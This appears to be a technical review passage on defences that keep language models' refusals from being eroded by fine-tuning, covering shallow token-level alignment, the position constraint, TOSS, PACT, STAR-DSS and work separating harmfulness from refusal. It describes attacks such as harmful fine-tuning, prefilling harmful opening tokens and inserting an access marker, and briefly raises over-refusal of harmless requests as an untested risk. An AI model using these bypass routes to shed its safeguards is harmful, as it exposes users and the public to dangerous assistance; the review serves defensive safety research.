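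A filtered model still needs to refuse harmful requests, because a user can supply the information it never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but warns that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets from a search or another tool. Rathi and Radford recommend combining filtering with safeguards added after pretraining.

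*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and controls access to it. Its method trains the model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software inserts the marker at the start of the model's reply, and the model refuses users who paste it into their prompts. This method can work while the developer runs the model, and it would let approved researchers use the full model. It offers little protection once the weights are public, since anyone running the model can insert the marker.

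## Protecting refusals by weighting tokens during fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and later fine-tuning can undo part of this training even when the new data are harmless. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage by attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 such requests, attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, and to 15.4% after fine-tuning on database queries. For Gemma-1.1-7B, it changed by at most about one percentage point on the same data. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples raised attack success above 80% for both models. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the companies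 can't check every example by hand.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

In tests with harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and this opening largely determines the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the attack success rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Models learn in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

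The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely just by making its first token very unlikely. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the chat models' predictions on harmful answers with those of their base models. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later, which fits the earlier finding that alignment tuning mainly changes stylistic words near the start of an answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time.

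Qi and colleagues suggest that models don't learn to refuse partway through an answer because people who write example answers don't start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever gets a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) turns this into a theorem about gradients. If the base model already continues a response consistently with its opening, the gradient stays concentrated on early positions throughout training, and predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's. Intuitively, the base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well once "I cannot" is in the context, so by the 1 − p rule those tokens produce small gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a more general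 cause, that early tokens collect gradient from many loss terms because they influence every later prediction. That would hold for any text, so it can't explain by itself why refusals in particular end up shallow.

Other training methods can strengthen safety later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, masking those tokens from the loss. Harmful continuations after five such tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The retrained model also kept its refusals better in later fine-tuning. Attack success after training on conversation summaries was 2.1% instead of 23.4%, though training on harmful data still raised it to 55%.

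### Constraining the early positions

Fine-tuning also changes the first tokens fastest. With harmful data, this happens because the chat model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. For harmless data, Qi and colleagues propose that the cause is a mismatch in how answers begin. Chat models give a high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" for ordinary requests, but task data usually begin directly with the answer. This produces large gradients at the first positions, which may disturb the refusal openings too. Most of the damage did come early, as the first ten training steps on conversation summaries raised attack success to 22.1% and the remaining 600 or so added only a few points.

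Their remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move each position away from the original chat model. The loss at position t is

−(2/β_t) log σ(β_t log(p / p_orig)),

where σ is the logistic function, p is the probability of the correct token under the model in training, p_orig is its probability under the original model, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

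w = 2p_orig^β / (p^β + p_orig^β).

Like the NPO weight, this weight starts at 1, but it shrinks as the token becomes more likely rather than less likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

| Position in the response | β | Weight after a tenfold rise in p | Weight after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
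| 2–5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The formula does not depend on whether a token relates to safety. In the response "was born in Oslo", "Oslo" is the fourth token. Once its probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.20, its weight has fallen to 0.02 and the model almost stops learning it. If "Oslo" were the tenth token of a longer response, the model could learn the fact nearly as fast as usual.

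On three kinds of harmful fine-tuning data, the constraint reduced attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 80–91% to 5–11%. The bias towards early positions was important. A uniform β of 0.1 left attack success on harmful examples at 86.2%. A uniform β of 2 lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then scored only 2.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning and 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The drop was smaller on the other harmless tasks. On database queries, for example, the model scored 92.6% instead of 99.1%.

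Unlike the ordinary runs, these constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. An appendix separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, gradual start | Constrained | Constrained, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
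| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The constraint provides most of the protection when the fine-tuning data are harmful. On harmless data, a gradual start alone protected refusals almost as well, and the model scored 41.6% in mathematics, compared with 37.4% for the constrained model. A developer who knows the data are harmless may therefore need a gentler learning-rate schedule more than token weights.

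### Dropping the tokens that weaken refusals

A simpler way to protect the opening is to mask it, leaving its tokens out of the loss. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the first five tokens of every response. The fine-tuned model was safer on HEx-PHI than after ordinary training but worse at the task it was meant to learn. Many harmless responses begin with the answer, such as "D" for a multiple-choice question, so the mask removed what the model most needed to learn. Li and colleagues also found that some later tokens moved the model towards unsafe behaviour, and the mask left those in the loss.

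Their method, TOSS, selects tokens with two reference models. One is a task model, fine-tuned on a small sample of good task data. The other is a safety-degraded model, fine-tuned on harmful exchanges. A token's score is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the degraded one:

score = log(p_degraded / p_task).

The formula has the same form as excess loss, but TOSS drops the highest-scoring tokens, while Rho-1 would keep them. TOSS ranks all response tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%. Suppose a reply to a harmful request begins with "Sure", and the task model gives this word a probability of 0.02 while the degraded model gives it 0.60. The score is 3.40, so TOSS would probably mask it. Neither model was trained on text about Mara Veld, so both give "Oslo" a probability of about 0.02, the score is 0, and the fact stays in the loss.

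Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mix of 90,000 ordinary examples from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data in the standard way. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the tested model's answer, so 50 means no difference. SEAL is an earlier method that filters whole examples, and TOSS-Pro is a version of TOSS that improves the degraded model in rounds. The table also gives two absolute measures on HEx-PHI: the share of answers without a recognised refusal phrase, and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5.

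| Method | Win rate, HEx-PHI | No refusal phrase (%) | Harmfulness | Win rate, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.0 | 87.0 | 4.18 | 50.0 |
| Random tokens dropped | 65.0 | 82.7 | 3.52 | 48.0 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 73.9 | 3.02 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 54.5 | 2.72 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 43.6 | 2.09 | 68.9 |

The win rate of 87.5% came from comparisons with a model that had lost most of its refusals. An answer can win by being only somewhat less harmful, so the win rate doesn't measure how often the model refuses or how far it is from the model before fine-tuning. Dropping tokens at random won 65% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, even though it reduced the share of answers without a refusal phrase by only four percentage points. After TOSS, more than half the answers to harmful requests still contained no refusal phrase. That figure may overstate the danger, because it is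 based on a fixed list of phrases and some TOSS models refused in unusual words, such as an answer that began "Oh no, little one!" But the harmfulness score, which a language model assigns, is also well above the minimum of 1 for TOSS.

The comparison with SEAL is also uneven, because SEAL dropped 10% of the examples while TOSS dropped 10% of the tokens. SEAL's 10% was about 11,200 examples, and 22,000 were harmful, so even a perfect filter would have left nearly half the harmful ones in. TOSS could take its 10% mostly from the harmful responses, and it did drop a much larger share of the tokens there than elsewhere. Li and colleagues report that TOSS stayed ahead of SEAL at every drop rate they tried, which partly answers this objection.

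The ablations support using both reference models. Using only the degraded model made the fine-tuned model safer but much worse at the task. Using only the task model improved task results but not safety. Dropping the same share of tokens from every response, instead of ranking tokens across all responses, made the model much less safe because it left harmful text in the loss and removed useful words from harmless examples.

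TOSS depends heavily on the degraded model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, reducing that model's training set from 1,300 harmful examples to 500 lowered the win rate on HEx-PHI from about 70 to 44, which is worse than no selection. TOSS-Pro prevented this drop by finding the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens in each round and adding them to the degraded model's training data. After two rounds, the win rate was about 74 whether the first degraded model had trained on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 examples.

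The method had much less to remove from harmless data. Li and colleagues built a set of ordinary examples, including some known to weaken refusals without being harmful themselves. With this data, TOSS won 55.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI and SEAL won 55.6%.

### Constraining vocabulary items

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) protect particular words wherever they occur. Their method, PACT, looks for vocabulary items that safety training made more likely. The researchers have a chat model answer harmful questions, and at every position in its answers they subtract the base model's probability for each vocabulary item from the chat model's. They then average the differences for each item and keep the 50 items with the largest averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include refusal words such as "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also ordinary grammatical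 items such as "can", "or", "but" and the comma.

To test whether these items affect safety, Wang and colleagues changed their logits while the model was writing. They call the model Qwen2.5-7B. It is apparently the base model, since its attack success of 33.5% is far above the 3% they report for the chat version on the same benchmark. Adding 5 to the logit of each of the 50 items lowered attack success to 0.5%, and blocking all 50 raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to 50 random items left it at 35.0% and 34.0%, respectively.

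Adding 5 to an item's logit multiplies its odds against the unboosted vocabulary by almost 150 at every step. That may be enough to make the model refuse almost any request, and the researchers did not report the effect on harmless ones. Blocking the items is a better test of whether safe behaviour needs them. It raised attack success by only eight points, so the model evidently had other ways to avoid harmful answers. Testing the chat version would give more information about what safety training had added.

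During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 3. At each response position, it takes the original chat model's probabilities for the 50 items, multiplies each by the item's average difference from the first step, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target to the fine-tuned model's probabilities over the same items.

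If PACT rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities in the same way, the penalty constrains the proportions among the 50 items but not their total. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.80 and "cannot" 0.04, and fine-tuning reduces these to 0.08 and 0.004 while "Sure" takes the rest. The penalty stays the same because the proportions haven't changed. In practice, the penalty helped keep up the logits of the protected items over the first four positions, though they still drifted down. The weighting also makes the target differ from the original model before fine-tuning starts, so the penalty pulls the model beyond its original behaviour, towards the items most typical of refusals.

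When a training example contains a harmful answer, having that text in context makes the original model less likely to refuse. This weakens the target, so PACT also computes the original model's logits with the user's prompt removed and mixes the two sets. The logits computed without the prompt make up between 27% and 73% of the mix at the early positions, and their share fades later in the response.

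The main experiments used 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, the position constraint of Qi and colleagues, and PACT. It reports attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the original Qwen, Llama and Gemma models scored 7.0%, 9.5% and 0%.

| Model and task | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: positions | Accuracy: PACT | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: positions | Attack success: PACT |
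|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

PACT protected refusals much better than the position constraint in all five cases, with little loss of accuracy. The position constraint did far worse here than in its own paper. Training length may be one reason, because a weight that fades slows a change in the model but doesn't reverse it. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples for about 50 steps, while these runs took about 7,500 much smaller steps.

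The choice of vocabulary items explains only a small part of PACT's reduction in attack success. On news topics, a penalty over the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 items lowered it to 69.0%, weighting the items lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the target computed without the prompt lowered it to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues did not try that target with the whole vocabulary or with 50 random items, so the experiments don't show that the 50 chosen items are necessary.

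When the news data contained no harmful examples, PACT had little room to improve safety. Attack success on HarmBench was 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with PACT, while accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6% with PACT. Training with PACT also took 1.6 times as long and used 1.8 times as much memory.

The paper reports no test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Accuracy on mathematics or news topics can't replace such a test, because those questions don't resemble harmful requests. The omission matters more for PACT than for most methods. Its target favours refusal words, and attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded less often after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful than before. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have begun refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

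### Weighting by a guard model

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) takes its weights from a guard model, a classifier that companies normally use to label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Its method, STAR-DSS, gives the guard model the response a few words at a time. The score s is the probability the guard model gives to "safe" after reading the response so far. Each token's loss is then

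s · ℓ + (1 − s) · λ · KL,

where ℓ is the ordinary token loss, KL is the divergence of the fine-tuned model's prediction from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of that term. In a harmless text s is close to 1, so the model learns "Oslo" at full weight in any position. Where a response turns harmful, s drops, and the loss pulls the model back to its original predictions instead of merely masking the text.

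The tests on Llama-3.2-1B compared this method with the position constraint and with a filter that used the same guard model to discard whole examples. One dataset contained only harmful examples, and the other mixed school mathematics, harmful examples and safe refusals in a ratio of 9:1:1. Safety is the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Method | Safety, harmful data | Safety, mixed data | Mathematics, mixed data |
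|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 73.9 | 35.0 |
| Filtering whole examples | 56.4 | 83.3 | 35.6 |
| Position constraint | 35.8 | 44.6 | 8.0 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1 | 86.1 | 35.1 |

On the mixed data, the simple filter came within three points of STAR-DSS. The position constraint was less safe than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it kept the model from learning the openings of the safe refusals as well as those of the harmful answers. The constraint also made the model learn mathematics more slowly, as the example of "Oslo" in fourth position suggests.

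The advantage of scoring partial responses is clearer when the guard model makes mistakes. If a filter accepts a harmful example, the model trains on all of it. With a weaker guard model that missed 18% of harmful examples instead of 3%, safety on a second benchmark fell by 23 points for the filter and by 4 for STAR-DSS. Some responses hide harmful text behind a harmless opening or ending. A reassuring ending can mislead a guard model that reads the whole response, but it can't change the scores of the text before it. The position constraint, which only weakly restricts later tokens, failed against a reassuring opening longer than five tokens.

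The paper also proves that training increases harmfulness by at most √(2ε) plus the guard model's worst error rate, where ε is the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models over whole responses. This bound gives little information about the method, because a standard inequality already limits the increase to √(2ε) for any fine-tuned model. That limit reaches 100% when ε is 0.5, which is a small divergence for an answer of several hundred tokens.

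### How the remedies differ

The remedies fail in different cases because they work differently. TOSS removes harmful tokens from the loss but does nothing to preserve refusals, which training on the remaining tokens can still weaken. If the harm comes from thousands of harmless answers that each make the model slightly less likely to refuse, there may be no small group of tokens to drop. TOSS's weak result on harmless data is consistent with this.

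The position constraint needs no harmful data, guard model or word list. But it treats every early token as a possible refusal, so it interferes most with tasks that have short answers. It also relies on harm beginning in the opening of the response.

PACT constrains the listed words at every position and leaves the rest of the vocabulary free, which lets the model learn short answers. But a word list can miss some refusals. Models can decline in many ways, as the odd replies after TOSS training show, and a list made from one model's refusals reflects that model's habits. Wang and colleagues had to make a new list for each model, and Gemma's top ten included "purpose" and "helpful". With PACT, attack success on HarmBench rose only from 1.5% to 5.5% when they placed a refusal sentence in front of harmful training answers. The rise was probably small because the penalty continues after the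 opening.

No study has compared TOSS with PACT or STAR-DSS on the same data. Their published results come from tests with different models, proportions of harmful examples and judges, so we can't tell from them which method is safest.

### Protecting the judgement or the wording

A refusal involves judging that a request is harmful and responding accordingly, but these two steps can occur separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each in the hidden states of chat models. Moving the hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the request. A model may also refuse a request it internally represents as harmless.

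Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harm. In related work, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted responses partway through and inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the response had run. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore leave the model's representation of harm mostly intact but stop it from affecting what the model writes.

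If that is right, a method that protects only the wording could still be useful, as long as the original judgement still determines when the wording appears. The position constraint is at least consistent with this condition, because its target is the original model's prediction given the full request, so it encourages a refusal opening only where the original model would have given one. But it applies only to the training texts, so when these contain no harmful requests, any protection for such requests has to come from generalisation.

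PACT is further from protecting the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful. Part of its target comes from the original model with the request removed. At the first position of a response, that part is the same for every example, so it can't depend on whether the request is harmful. This part also produced most of PACT's gain. It may work by making the model more likely to refuse in general, which would explain the low attack success but also lead to over-refusal.

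TOSS and STAR-DSS use separate models, either a pair of reference models or a guard model, to identify dangerous tokens. Fine-tuning therefore never requires the trained model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model keeps only whatever ability it already had to do so, to the extent that the remaining training doesn't disturb it.

Pairs of similar requests would distinguish the two kinds of protection. A model that has kept its judgement should refuse to help poison someone but still explain which household products are poisonous to a child, while one that has kept only the wording might refuse both. TOSS comes closest to such a test, reporting that models wrongly refused 0.95% of requests after TOSS and 1.19% after ordinary fine-tuning. But those requests were ordinary SlimOrca tasks, so even a model that refuses at the mention of poison would do well on them. The same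 difficulty arose with filtered models, which could refuse medical questions because the words were unfamiliar.

Two newer methods target the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, both while it reads the request and while it writes the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies, so that safety training changes predictions throughout the assessment and not just in the first few tokens. Replacing the written decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the decision inserted, so the reply depends on the written judgement even when that judgement is wrong.
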